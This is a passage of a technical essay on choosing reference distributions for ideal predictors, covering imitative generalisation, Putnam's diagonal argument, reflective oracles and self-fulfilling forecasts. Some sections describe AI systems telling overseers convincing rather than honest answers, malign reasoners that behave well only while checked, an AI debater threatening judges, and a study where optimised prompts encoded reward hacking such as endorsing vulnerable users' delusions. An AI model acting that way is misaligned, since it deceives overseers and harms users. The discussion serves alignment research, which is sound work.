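The physical references that exclude simulators fix the world before anyone asks a question. Using actual performance as the reference fixes the world completely, which leaves most cases undefined. The quantum and macrostate versions fix the laws, a starting state and a deadline, and let only the later details vary. Each of these restrictions excludes some simulators, but the restrictions come from people who wanted predictions about an unsimulated Earth, not from physics.

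## Using human judgement as the reference

People who choose a starting state and a deadline to keep simulators out are already relying on their own sense of what a reasonable prediction looks like. They could also make human judgement the standard. In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Finnveden defines the correct way to generalise from a body of text as the way people would generalise if they became really good at predicting it. Nobody lives long enough to read a language model's training data, so the definition refers to an idealised person who has absorbed all of it and still has ordinary human ideas about what is plausible.

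### What people would say and what they would conclude

This standard differs from predicting what people would actually say. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, gives an example with photographs of dogs. The labelled photographs cover many breeds, and every husky in them happens to be standing on snow. The people who will label new photographs are familiar with dogs but don't know the breeds. Somebody shows them a husky on grass and asks its breed.

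If there are 100 breeds, these people can only guess, so they give "husky" a probability of about 1 per cent. If they had first studied the whole collection, they would have noticed that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, and would give "husky" a high probability. This second answer is the correct one under the human standard. A neural network trained on the collection may classify the dog as another breed. The rule "many white pixels in the bottom half" fits the labelled huskies as well as "fluffy and wolf-like" does, and the network is not particularly likely to learn the rule about the dog instead.

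The gap can be wider when a predictor knows more than the people who check it. Paul Christiano gives the example of a system that models Alice's thoughts to predict what she will say next. People can check its forecasts of her words, but not its answer when they ask whether she is happy. If they reward answers that seem right to them, the system may learn to give the answer they would find most convincing. That can be easier to learn than honest reporting, because honesty needs extra machinery to translate the system's model of Alice into words.

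### Direct and indirect models

Christiano thinks the prior implicit in a neural network is itself a safety problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), which reviews his essay *Better priors as a safety problem*, describes this prior as everything in the network's design and training that makes it more likely to fit some functions than others. Engineers chose those features because they work well on the data they have, not because they match reasonable beliefs about the world.

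He distinguishes two ways a prior can contain a good prediction. A direct model describes the world and computes what will happen in it. An indirect model describes a reasoner that forms its own beliefs about the world. The exec trick in python^10 was a simple indirect case, since the program first set up a better language and then used it.

Christiano expects indirect models to dominate conventional universal priors, because a random program is a poor first guess about the world. A reasoner could make a better guess by thinking before it sees any data. It could set aside worlds that do not explain why it exists and worlds where its choices make no difference. This eliminates the vast majority of programs and leaves much more weight for the real world. If the improvement saves more bits than it takes to describe the reasoner, the indirect model gets more weight than the direct one.

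Like the simulators described earlier, this reasoner may predict well only while somebody is checking. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes pointed out that errors in the training data make this problem worse. An agent that reasons about how people produced the labels can correctly predict a mislabelled example that an honest model of the world gets wrong. If the agent saves one bit on each of 10,000 errors, it can be almost 10,000 bits longer than the honest model and still score better.

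Christiano also worries that the network's prior favours some aims over others. People may be able to check whether a plan will produce a lot of paperclips, at least over short periods, and a network may extend what it learns to longer ones. It is much harder to check whether a plan will be good for people in the long run. Systems with the simpler aim could then use everything they know to pursue it, while systems meant to serve people could not. People do well only if one particular quantity is predictable, but there is a danger if *any* long-term goal is predictable.

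His solution is to give the system a prior so good that no reasoner inside it can expect to do better. He thinks this is roughly why it seems absurd to conclude that the world is some rational agent's dream, since the agent would have no reason to give the real world a higher probability than the right prior does. When commenters pressed him on the simulation argument, he said that most people like us are in simulations if you simply count them, that this is unclear under a more realistic weighting, and that he would rather have left the subject out.

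### Scoring a set of background claims

Christiano proposed a way to obtain such a prior in 2020 and called it learning the prior. Barnes's name for it is imitative generalisation. His example is forecasting. Suppose there is a record of questions from the last few years with known answers, and somebody needs forecasts about the coming years. If the record is short, a person can read it and make the forecasts. If there are too many new questions for one person, a network can learn to imitate the person's forecasts on a random sample of them and then answer the rest. The full procedure is for records that are too long for anybody to read:

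1. Write a candidate *Z*, a few pages of background claims. It might include methods for extrapolating trends, some important assumptions, and estimates such as "each infected person infects between two and three others".
2. Ask people how plausible *Z* is on its face. Their answer is Prior(*Z*).
3. For each past question *x* with known answer *y*, ask people to forecast the answer on the assumption that *Z* is true. The probability they give to *y* is *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*).
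4. Search for the *Z* with the highest value of

log Prior(*Z*) + the sum of log *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*) over all past questions.

5. Give the winning *Z* to people, have them answer a random sample of the new questions, and train a network to imitate those answers on the rest.

Each person only has to think about one question at a time. The search would require far too many human judgements, so networks learn to imitate the people in steps 2 and 3 as well. Barnes suggests asking people which of two candidates is more plausible, which is easier than asking for a probability.

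The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, without the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Barnes notes that if the judgements are consistent, the result is the same as if the person had updated on the entire record. Christiano intends *Z* to express a range of beliefs, as the estimate of infections does, so that it represents a full posterior. *Notes on Learning the Prior* objects that the procedure as written seems to yield only the most probable set of claims. Either way, people replace the reference machine. Christiano compares them to the programming language of a universal prior, and *Z* to the program.

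Suppose, with invented numbers, that one guidebook identifies huskies by snow and the other by their wolf-like appearance. People give the snow guidebook a prior of 2^-30, because a breed shouldn't depend on the background, and the other 2^-12. Snow is easy to spot, so readers of the first guidebook give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each husky, against 0.97 for readers of the second. Over 100 huskies, the first loses 1.4 bits and the second 4.4. Adding 30 and 12 bits for the priors gives totals of 31.4 and 16.4, so the second guidebook scores much better.

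But with 1,000 huskies, the totals are 44.5 and 55.9, and the snow guidebook wins. People judge plausibility once, while small advantages in fit add up over the whole record. A better *Z* would describe the wolf-like dog and add that all the huskies in this collection were photographed on snow. It would fit as well as the snow guidebook, people would find it quite believable, and it would lead them to label the husky on grass correctly. But the search has to find this *Z*, and human judgement doesn't help with a candidate that nobody has proposed.

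The accuracy guarantee resembles the one for universal mixtures. The winning *Z* has the highest total score, so its loss on the record exceeds any rival's by at most −log Prior(rival). But the guarantee covers only rivals that people can write down and use, and only the questions in the record.

### Claims too long to read

A few pages can't hold everything a network learns from billions of examples. Christiano therefore allows *Z* to be as long as a library and has machines help people use it. Two AI systems could debate what *Z* implies about a question, each citing short passages, while a person judges the debate without reading the rest. Alternatively, a model could summarize *Z*, then summarize the summaries, until the result is short enough for a person to read.

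This may work for forecasting, because a person looking at a wolf-like dog needs only the passages about wolf-like dogs. Judging the plausibility of the whole library is much harder. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that many claims can each be almost certain yet very unlikely to all be true. If 1,000 independent claims each have a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 0.004 per cent. Real claims depend on one another, so the correct figure is between that and 99 per cent, but people can consider only a few claims at once.

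In 2022, Geoffrey Irving asked whether judgements about small groups of claims could be combined into a judgement about all of them. In general they can't. Suppose a four-sided die is rolled, and three claims say that the result is 1 or 2, 1 or 3, and 1 or 4. Each claim has probability 1/2, each pair is true together with probability 1/4, and all three are true together with probability 1/4. If the third claim is changed to "2 or 3", the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but the three claims can no longer all be true. A dishonest debater could therefore quote the correct figures for every pair and persuade a judge that an impossible claim was fairly plausible. Irving hopes that researchers can identify the cases where this happens and either prevent such arguments or show that they always have a simple rebuttal.

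Christiano later came to think that *Z* would have to look a lot like the weights of the neural network it was competing with. Barnes had considered a version in which *Z* is a network with written annotations, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People would judge whether the annotations make sense. If a "snow detector" could activate the "husky detector" without any contribution from ears, tail or coat, they would mark the whole annotated network as implausible. This would let people use skills that are difficult to put into words. But nobody knows what annotations would let a person understand everything a large network has learned, and Barnes thinks finding them will be especially hard in fields such as protein folding, where people have no natural aptitude.

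At the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and his colleagues kept the search for *Z* as one step in a larger plan. They expected the most useful instructions to be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". They therefore needed a separate method to translate the simulation into things people care about, such as who is alive. They thought most of the difficulty lay in this translation. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a method could work even in the worst case.

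### Whose judgement, and how good

People are bad at assigning probabilities even to fairly simple statements, and one critic of Barnes's post called this the main reason we need science. Barnes replied that nobody has anything better than the considered judgement of people with machine assistance. People can adopt a network's prior if they decide it is better than their own. She added that science mostly supplies more data, and that scientists still rely on a prior when they prefer simple and elegant theories to the infinitely many others that fit the data.

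The reply is convincing where data keep arriving. A nineteenth-century physicist would probably have found quantum mechanics much less plausible than many false theories, but experiments would have corrected him. When two theories agree on everything in the record, however, the choice between them depends on intuition, even if that intuition is bad. Human judgement is therefore a safer reference for questions about documents and their authors, which people understand fairly well, than for questions about the interior of a neutron star.

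It also matters who is judging. In the AXRP interview, Barnes says that the best answer to a question depends on why someone is asking it. For example, "Am I sitting still?" has different answers for a person in a chair and for an astronomer. Judges may also fail to follow their instructions. In American competitive debating, some teams argue that the judge has a moral duty to let them win, whatever the facts, and an AI debater might tell judges that they will suffer horribly unless they choose its side. Barnes acknowledges that research up to then had mostly assumed that people would follow the rules.

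A full definition would have to specify the people, how much time they have, what tools they use and how they are protected from manipulation. Different choices would change Prior(*Z*), much as different reference machines change description lengths. But people's judgements differ far less than description lengths can. Almost everybody finds "green" more natural than "grue", whereas any strange continuation has a short description on some universal machine.

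Simulators could also influence the standard through the judges' own beliefs. Finnveden says in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that the judges would have to assume they are not in a simulation. Otherwise, careful judges who accepted the simulation argument would predict whatever they thought simulators wanted. One commenter there nevertheless considers human priors the only feasible option of the three, partly because people could notice a self-fulfilling forecast and refuse to take part.

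### Imitation is also prediction

Even if the standard is safe, the networks that imitate the judges have their own priors, and those may favour malign hypotheses. Christiano's main protection is that each network only answers questions from the same pool as its training examples. People do the generalising from past to future, and they can check any of the network's answers.

A commenter found a gap in this. Suppose a network trains on *N* human answers and then answers 10*N* more questions from the same pool. If it gives a catastrophic answer at random with probability 1/(10*N*) each time, it has about a 90 per cent chance of giving none in training and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that his method only limits average errors and that rare failures need another remedy, such as searching for inputs that cause them. He still considered it progress,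 because without *Z* people wouldn't know enough to recognise a bad answer when they found one.

Another commenter asked how a possibly malign learner could produce a prior that people know is not malign. Agents able to exploit the network's prior would also have strong reason to bias *Z* and to make the bias look harmless. The design offers some resistance because it rewards the forecasting network for matching human judgement and never for fitting the record. Facts about the world can therefore improve the score only through *Z*, where people can read them. This is reassuring if *Z* is a few pages long, but nobody knows how to read a *Z* as large as a neural network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* concludes that the scheme does little about systems that imitate people only until stopping serves their goals.

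Malign hypotheses in the networks that imitate humans are a smaller problem for choosing a reference distribution than they are for engineers. They would spoil an attempt to compute the human answer, but they wouldn't change the answer itself. Under the Solomonoff prior, by contrast, even a perfect computation would include the simulators' influence.

### Partial tests

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. Barnes said on AXRP in 2021 that she had no version in mind that "actually seems like it would work", although the direction seemed right to her. The following year, *Notes on Learning the Prior* asked whether to give up and left the question open.

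The closest experiment is in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). Biddulph and colleagues kept a language model's weights fixed while a second language model repeatedly revised its instructions to earn more reward. All three test settings had flawed reward rules under which cheating earned more reward. In one, the model earned more by endorsing the delusions of users who had trusted AI advice before, and one set of optimised instructions included a plain explanation of how to identify those users and what to tell them.

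Optimised instructions that led to frequent cheating described it in a large majority of cases. Models that had learned to cheat through ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When another language model deleted the passages about cheating from the instructions, cheating generally fell and real performance improved, although a few leftover phrases still encouraged cheating indirectly. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, and showing the optimiser examples from the reinforcement-trained model closed only part of the gap.

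A commenter noticed the experiment's similarity to imitative generalisation and knew of no other empirical work on it. The instructions correspond to *Z*, and the results support Barnes's concern that some skills are hard to express in words. But the search rewarded only performance, and plausibility was considered only in a later edit, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human prior would have steered the search away from cheating.

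Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, do include something like Prior(*Z*). They study why instructions optimised on a few examples often work on new ones, and attribute this partly to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Favouring low-perplexity instructions acts as a prior, which they use to prove useful limits on the error even when data are scarce. This supports scoring a text by both naturalness and fit. However, a fluent falsehood can have low perplexity, so the measure is a poor substitute for asking people whether they believe the text.

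### The human answer to RSA-2048

Suppose the idealised reader, who has absorbed all existing text, sees a document that opens with the two primes. We first have to settle whether the reader has a computer. The primes have about 309 digits each, and few people would multiply them by hand. A reader who can't check them should suspect a hoax, because anyone can type two long numbers and claim that they are the factors. In that case, the next line is probably a joke or a boast. A reader with a computer can confirm the factors at once and rule out a hoax. Someone who was really good at predicting text would surely do the multiplication, but the definition should specify that the reader does it.

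Existing text can't distinguish between sets of claims that differ only about such documents, so the choice between them depends on Prior(*Z*). One set might include the claim that documents come from people and their machines. Another might add that, at this one point, a program with no human history behind it tries every possible divisor and prints the result. Almost anybody would find the addition absurd, however few bits it takes to encode on some reference machine. The human standard therefore gives the same answer as the quantum measure, that a person or a human-built machine produced the document.

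The quantum measure, as Finnveden set it up, admits only authors who had the factors by 2020, while human readers can also consider authors who got them later. Readers' opinions depend on what they know. In 2020 they might have explained the factors mainly by a leak, an intelligence service or a quantum computer in some future decade. Readers in December 2026 know that Claude found the factors of RSA-896 and that two AI companies are withholding new attacks on cryptography. They would give much more weight to an AI system that had found a factoring method, and might expect the next line to describe it.

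People can't tell a probability of 2^-50 from one of 2^-60, but they can say which of two explanations seems more likely. Suppose one panel thinks a leak is three times as likely as a secret method, and another panel thinks the reverse. If these are the only two explanations, the probability of a leak is 75 per cent for the first panel and 25 per cent for the second. The odds differ by a factor of nine, far less than they changed when we switched between reference machines *U* and *V* in the earlier example.

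## Letting the predictor describe a world that contains it

An embedded predictor is part of the world it predicts. People read its forecasts and act on them, and the results appear in its later data. By contrast, people who judge a document that opens with the factors of RSA-2048 are not part of that document.

An ordinary computer program, such as a language model on a server, is a computable part of the world, so the list of hypotheses behind the Solomonoff prior already includes worlds that contain it. A difficulty arises with a perfect predictor, one whose forecasts are the reference distribution's own probabilities. The true hypothesis about its world has to reproduce those probabilities, so the list must include something at least as hard to compute as the mixture of the whole list. Otherwise the reference distribution defines perfect prediction only for worlds that contain no perfect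 predictor.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can meet this requirement. His target was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's version of the argument, a universal predictor has to learn every computable sequence eventually, and it has to be computable itself. Suppose that some predictor satisfies both conditions, and build a sequence as follows:

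1. Run the predictor on the string so far to get its probabilities for 0 and 1.
2. The two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or less. Write down that symbol, or 0 if they are equal.
3. Go back to step 1 with the longer string.

Laplace's rule, for example, estimates the probability of a symbol as its count so far plus one, divided by the total count plus two. It starts by giving each symbol a probability of 1/2, so the construction makes the first symbol 0. The rule then gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so the second symbol is 1. The counts are now equal again, so the next two symbols are also 0 and 1. The construction therefore produces 010101 and so on, the alternating sequence from the first example of a hypothesis, and Laplace's rule never learns it.

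The same thing happens to any computable predictor. A program can run the predictor and print whichever symbol the predictor rates less likely, so the resulting sequence is computable. The predictor never gives the true symbol a probability above one half, so it loses at least 1,000 bits over 1,000 symbols. The program loses nothing, so the predictor's regret grows without limit, which contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable sequence. The program is hardly longer than the predictor, and it describes a world in which somebody reads each forecast and does the opposite.

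### Leaving some probability unassigned

Semimeasures, whose probabilities can add up to less than 1, avoid part of this problem. The reason is easier to see with programs that turn one number into another. Suppose an algorithm could list all the programs that always finish, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. The program that takes *n*, computes *f*ₙ(*n*) and adds 1 would also always finish, but it would differ from every program on the list. So no such algorithm exists. If the list may also include programs that run for ever on some inputs, the contradiction disappears. The new program could be number 17, for example, as long as it never finishes on the input 17.

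Semimeasures correspond to machines that may stop printing, so an algorithm can list all the semicomputable ones. A weighted sum of them is also semicomputable, so the universal mixture ξ is itself on the list.

A predictor has to output the ratio ξ(*x*1)/ξ(*x*), which is harder to approximate than ξ itself. Leike and Hutter proved in another 2015 paper that these forecasts are not semicomputable, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof.

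Suppose an algorithm could approximate the forecasts from below. The predictor learns every computable sequence, including an endless run of ones, so after enough ones it must give the next 1 a probability above 0.5. The algorithm can examine longer and longer runs in parallel until it finds one with such a forecast, then write down that run followed by a 0. It can then add ones until it again finds a forecast above 0.5, add another 0, and continue in the same way. Each search ends, so the whole sequence is computable. But the sequence contains infinitely many zeros, and the predictor gave each of them a probability below 0.5. The predictor therefore never learns this sequence, which is a contradiction.

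The forecasts are only limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to the right value, though not steadily from below. If we start again with a list of all limit-computable predictors, Putnam's argument applies one level higher, with a halting oracle in place of an ordinary computer, and likewise at every level above that. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) makes the same point about any deterministic oracle.

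If somebody consults an ideal Solomonoff predictor and does the opposite of what it forecasts, no hypothesis on the predictor's list describes their world, so the regret bound does not apply there.

### Predicting actions and observations together

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, avoids the question because it is defined as separate from its world. Its hypotheses take its actions as inputs and predict only what it observes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

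The most direct way to include the agent in the world it predicts is to apply one universal mixture to the whole record of alternating actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Other researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail.

In joint AIXI, hypotheses also gain weight by predicting the agent's own actions. Suppose hypothesis A predicts every observation with certainty but gives each of two possible actions a probability of 0.5, while B gives the true action a probability of 0.9 and the true observation 0.6. In each cycle, A gives the true action and observation a joint probability of 0.5, and B gives them 0.54. After 100 cycles, B's weight relative to A's has grown by a factor of about 2,200, although B is much worse at predicting observations. A hypothesis that predicted both well would eventually outweigh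 A and B, but the hypothesis class may not contain one, since AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe.

Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and then receives a copy of its choice. Using a theorem that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011, they show that for some sequences of actions, the forecasts never converge to the copied symbol. The total loss on the copied symbols grows without limit. AIXI's usual mixture has a bounded loss on the same symbols, because "copy the last action" is one of its hypotheses.

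The failure comes from the unassigned probability. Suppose the mixture gives the copy a probability of 0.6 and the other symbol 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 belongs to programs that print nothing more. Normalisation divides 0.6 and 0.1 by their sum, so the copy gets about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised mixture learns every deterministic environment, regardless of who chooses the actions. This implies that the probability of the wrong symbol shrinks to zero even before normalisation, although the probability that the record ends does not.

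They think normalisation is unlikely to solve the problem in random environments, though nobody has settled this. A mixture that updates its weights only on the observations does better, since it dominates AIXI's usual mixture and so has a bounded loss on the copies. It is also unclear how much the adversarial result matters in practice, because the harmful action sequences are incomputable and joint AIXI might never choose one. Whether joint AIXI learns to behave well when it selects its own actions is an open question.

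### An oracle that may toss a coin

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way to let the list contain worlds that use the predictor. They add an oracle that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine *M* prints 1 greater than *p*?" The machine can toss coins, and it can also consult the same oracle. The rules are

- if the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes;
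- if the probability is less than *p*, the oracle answers no;
- if the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

An oracle that follows these rules for every question is a reflective oracle. Each call gets an independent answer, even when the question is the same.

Now consider a machine that queries an oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always prints 0, so yes is wrong. Always answering no is also wrong, because the machine then always prints 1. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, so that the machine prints 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.3, the machine prints 1 with probability 0.7, and the rules then require the oracle to answer yes every time. The only consistent value is *q* = 1/2, which puts the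 machine exactly on the threshold, where the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

The threshold does not have to be one half. If a contrary machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 0.8, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.2, so the machine prints 1 with probability 0.8.

A predictor with access to the oracle can find such a probability by binary search. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty questions narrow the value to within one millionth. If a question tests the exact value, the oracle answers at random, but the search still converges because the value lies on the boundary of both halves.

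Against the first contrary machine, the predictor forecasts one half and loses 1 bit per symbol, as in Putnam's construction. This machine's output is random because it depends on a fresh answer from the oracle, so even the hypothesis that describes the machine perfectly loses 1 bit per symbol. The predictor's regret is therefore zero, whereas Putnam's sequence was deterministic and a short program could print it without any loss.

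### Finding a consistent oracle

Showing that one oracle can answer all questions consistently at once takes some work. An oracle can be represented as a table that lists its probability of answering yes to each possible question. The table determines how every machine behaves, and that behaviour determines which tables would be right. A reflective oracle is a table that is right about the behaviour it causes, which makes it a fixed point. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one exists, using a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies because the oracle may randomise at the threshold, where any probability of answering yes counts as right. If the right answer jumped from no to yes there, the theorem would not apply.

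This proof gives no method for finding the table, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) does. At stage *k*, its algorithm considers only the first *k* questions, rounds the oracle's probabilities to multiples of 2^-*k* and runs each machine for at most *k* steps. At stage 3, for example, there are three questions with nine possible values each, so there are 729 candidate tables. The algorithm can check in finite time whether a candidate already breaks the rules. It then tries to extend a surviving candidate to the next stage, and if no extension survives, it goes back and tries another candidate. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the algorithm eventually stops revising any given entry, and the entries converge to a reflective oracle.

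The oracle is therefore limit-computable, like the forecasts of the Solomonoff prior, so nobody can use it to decide whether programs halt. If they could, a machine could use that ability to compute the oracle's answer about that machine instead of querying the oracle, then deterministically do the opposite, and no answer would be consistent. Reflective oracles are less powerful than halting oracles because some of their answers are random.

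*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that AIXI is not limit-computable, although agents that come arbitrarily close to its performance are. Wyeth and Hutter think the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle deserves more appreciation, partly because it can handle worlds that contain agents like itself and is easier to approximate.

### A grain of truth

Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever without printing anything. The oracle must answer yes for any *p* below 0.3 and no for any *p* above 0.5. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the oracle must answer as if the machine's probability of printing 1 were a single number between 0.3 and 0.5. The oracle thus turns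 every machine into a probability distribution that sums to 1.

A mixture of all these distributions is itself the output of a machine with the same oracle. Its weights for the next forecast depend only on its earlier forecasts, so the definition is not circular. Leike and colleagues prove that this mixture belongs to the class and dominates every distribution in it. The three-line regret argument therefore applies with the same bound of −log *w*, and now covers worlds that contain the predictor.

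Game theorists express this kind of guarantee as a condition on beliefs. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies that the other players actually use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players whose priors meet this condition in a known, infinitely repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. The hard part is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

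Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their class of strategies has one for each date, which cooperates until that date or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. It also has a strategy that never defects first. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. But if "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response can fall outside the class. Before reflective oracles, researchers had found only toy classes that contained their own best responses. The class built with reflective oracles contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses.

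A player whose prior has a grain of truth can still make bad decisions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. Leike and colleagues construct priors under which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and could win all of them by always showing heads. Both players correctly predict the results of what they do. But each has a dogmatic prior, like the one that trapped AIXI, and expects disaster from any change, so neither tries one.

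Players who use Thompson sampling avoid this problem. They pick a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, act for a while as if it were true, then pick again. Leike and colleagues (2016) show that such players approach an equilibrium even in a game whose rules they have to learn. Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated or proved the result for ordinary Bayesian players in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and they provide a proof. The untested alternatives matter less for a predictor that takes no actions, because the regret bound covers everything it observes.

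### Learning one part of a record

The oracle also handles the copied actions that made joint AIXI fail. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* examines whether the mixture can compete with a model that predicts only part of the data. For example, the model "each observation copies the last action" predicts the observations but not the actions.

We can complete the partial model with a new hypothesis that follows it wherever it makes a prediction and uses the mixture's own probabilities everywhere else. Suppose this hypothesis has a weight of 2^-50 in the mixture. By the usual bound, the mixture's total loss is at most 50 bits greater than the hypothesis's. Both make identical forecasts of the actions, so any difference in loss comes from the observations. The mixture therefore loses at most 50 bits more than the partial model on all the observations together, even if an adversary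 chose every action.

With the ordinary Solomonoff prior, the argument fails at the first step. The completed hypothesis has to compute the mixture's forecasts, which are not semicomputable, so the hypothesis is not guaranteed to be on the list. A hypothesis can include the reflective mixture, which makes the mixture a better predictor even in a world where nobody reads its forecasts.

### An oracle for the mixture itself

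A reflective oracle answers questions about every machine, and a predictor then has to build its mixture from the answers. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, define an oracle that answers questions about the mixture directly. Let *h* be the record so far, and let λ_M(*h*) be the probability that machine *M* prints *h* when it has access to this oracle. The mixture is

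ρ(*h*) = the sum of 2^-(description length of *M*) × λ_M(*h*) over all permitted machines *M*,

and its forecast that the next symbol is *b* is ρ(*hb*)/ρ(*h*). The oracle receives *b*, *p* and *h*, and it answers yes if this forecast is greater than *p* and no if it is less. If they are equal, it may answer at random. A mixture that satisfies this definition is a reflective universal inductor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is at least one for every semicomputable universal prior, and that its forecasts converge to the truth with probability 1 in any world that a permitted machine can generate.

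Suppose a contrary world asks the oracle whether the inductor's forecast for 1 is above one half, then prints the opposite of the answer. After some data, this hypothesis has 90 per cent of the weight. The other hypotheses, which don't use the oracle, together give 1 a probability of 0.8. If the oracle always answered yes, the contrary world would print 0 and the forecast for 1 would be only 0.08, making the answer wrong. If it always answered no, the forecast would be 0.98, so that answer would be wrong too. The forecast must therefore be exactly 0.5, which happens when the contrary world prints 1 with probability about 0.467. The other hypotheses make the forecast slightly wrong, but this error vanishes as they lose weight.

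The two constructions have different strengths:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | any machine with access to the oracle | the mixture of all permitted machines |
| Machines that never finish | the oracle gives their missing probability to 0 or 1 | their missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Priors | different predictors can have different priors | every predictor shares one prior |
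| Calls to the oracle | no limit | a limit for each symbol, which the machine computes before its first call |
| Planning by agents | over an infinite future | over a finite number of steps, or approximately |

The treatment of machines that never finish matters most for a reference distribution. Suppose that after a strange opening, 90 per cent of the weight belongs to machines that will never print another symbol. A reflective oracle can fill in their forecasts in ways that do not depend on the length of any program, and these arbitrary numbers make up nine tenths of the prediction. The regret bound still holds, but as usual it constrains a single rare case only weakly. The inductor of Meulemans and colleagues leaves the 90 per cent unassigned, so only machines that do print something contribute to its forecast.

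Both constructions can assign weights to whole worlds that include the agent. A world with two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while a world with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. An agent whose prior favours shorter descriptions therefore treats its own behaviour as evidence about similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior has this property on every reference machine. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, their agent can expect the copy to make the same choice, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

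### Several consistent answers

The rules for these oracles can have more than one solution. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, there is a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must keep left or right. This game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a coin. The correct probability that a given driver keeps left is therefore 1, 0 or 1/2, depending on which oracle their world contains. The programs that describe the drivers are the same in all three cases, so preferring short programs does not determine which probability is correct. Self-fulfilling forecasts are ambiguous in the same way.

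The search algorithm of Leike and colleagues selects a single oracle, but which one it selects depends on the order in which it lists the questions and tries the candidates. Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether their inductor is unique even when the prior and the encoding of questions are fixed. Anyone who uses either construction as a reference distribution must therefore specify which solution they mean, as well as the reference machine.

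The choice of reference machine matters as much as before. Meulemans and colleagues show that for some reference machines, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never learns to choose what is best by its own beliefs, even though its prior contains a grain of truth. The oracle also doesn't settle whether the factors of RSA-2048 are more likely to come from a leak or a stray program.

Nobody can run these predictors either. At stage 10, the search for a reflective oracle already involves about 10^30 candidate tables, yet it covers only ten questions, far too few to be useful. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation would lose the grain of truth. They do see a parallel with neural networks trained on records of agents who predict one another, because such a network forecasts without simulating anybody and so cannot get stuck in an infinite regress. However,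 its forecast may be inconsistent with the behaviour it causes.

Malign hypotheses remain on the list too, and the oracle may even help them. Nostalgebraist doubted that simulators could work out the forecasts of an incomputable prior, but simulators in a world with one of these oracles can look them up.

One reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* expected the danger to disappear once researchers could handle predictors that are part of the world they predict. The regret bound now holds in that setting, but it still allows a malign hypothesis to make one harmful prediction at a well-chosen moment.

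## Handling predictions that change what they predict

With a reflective oracle, a consistent forecast exists even when people react to it, but there may be several, and which one is published can determine what happens. Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of an event once people have read the prediction *p*. If nobody reacts, *f*(*p*) is the same for every *p*, and only one prediction is right. If people do react, any *p* for which *f*(*p*) = *p* is a fixed point, and publishing it makes it correct.

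### Announcing a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If the published figure is below 0.5, most depositors stay calm and the real chance is 0.05. If it is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance is 0.99. Both 0.05 and 0.99 are therefore fixed points. Their expected logarithmic losses are

0.05 × log(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log(1/0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

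0.99 × log(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log(1/0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

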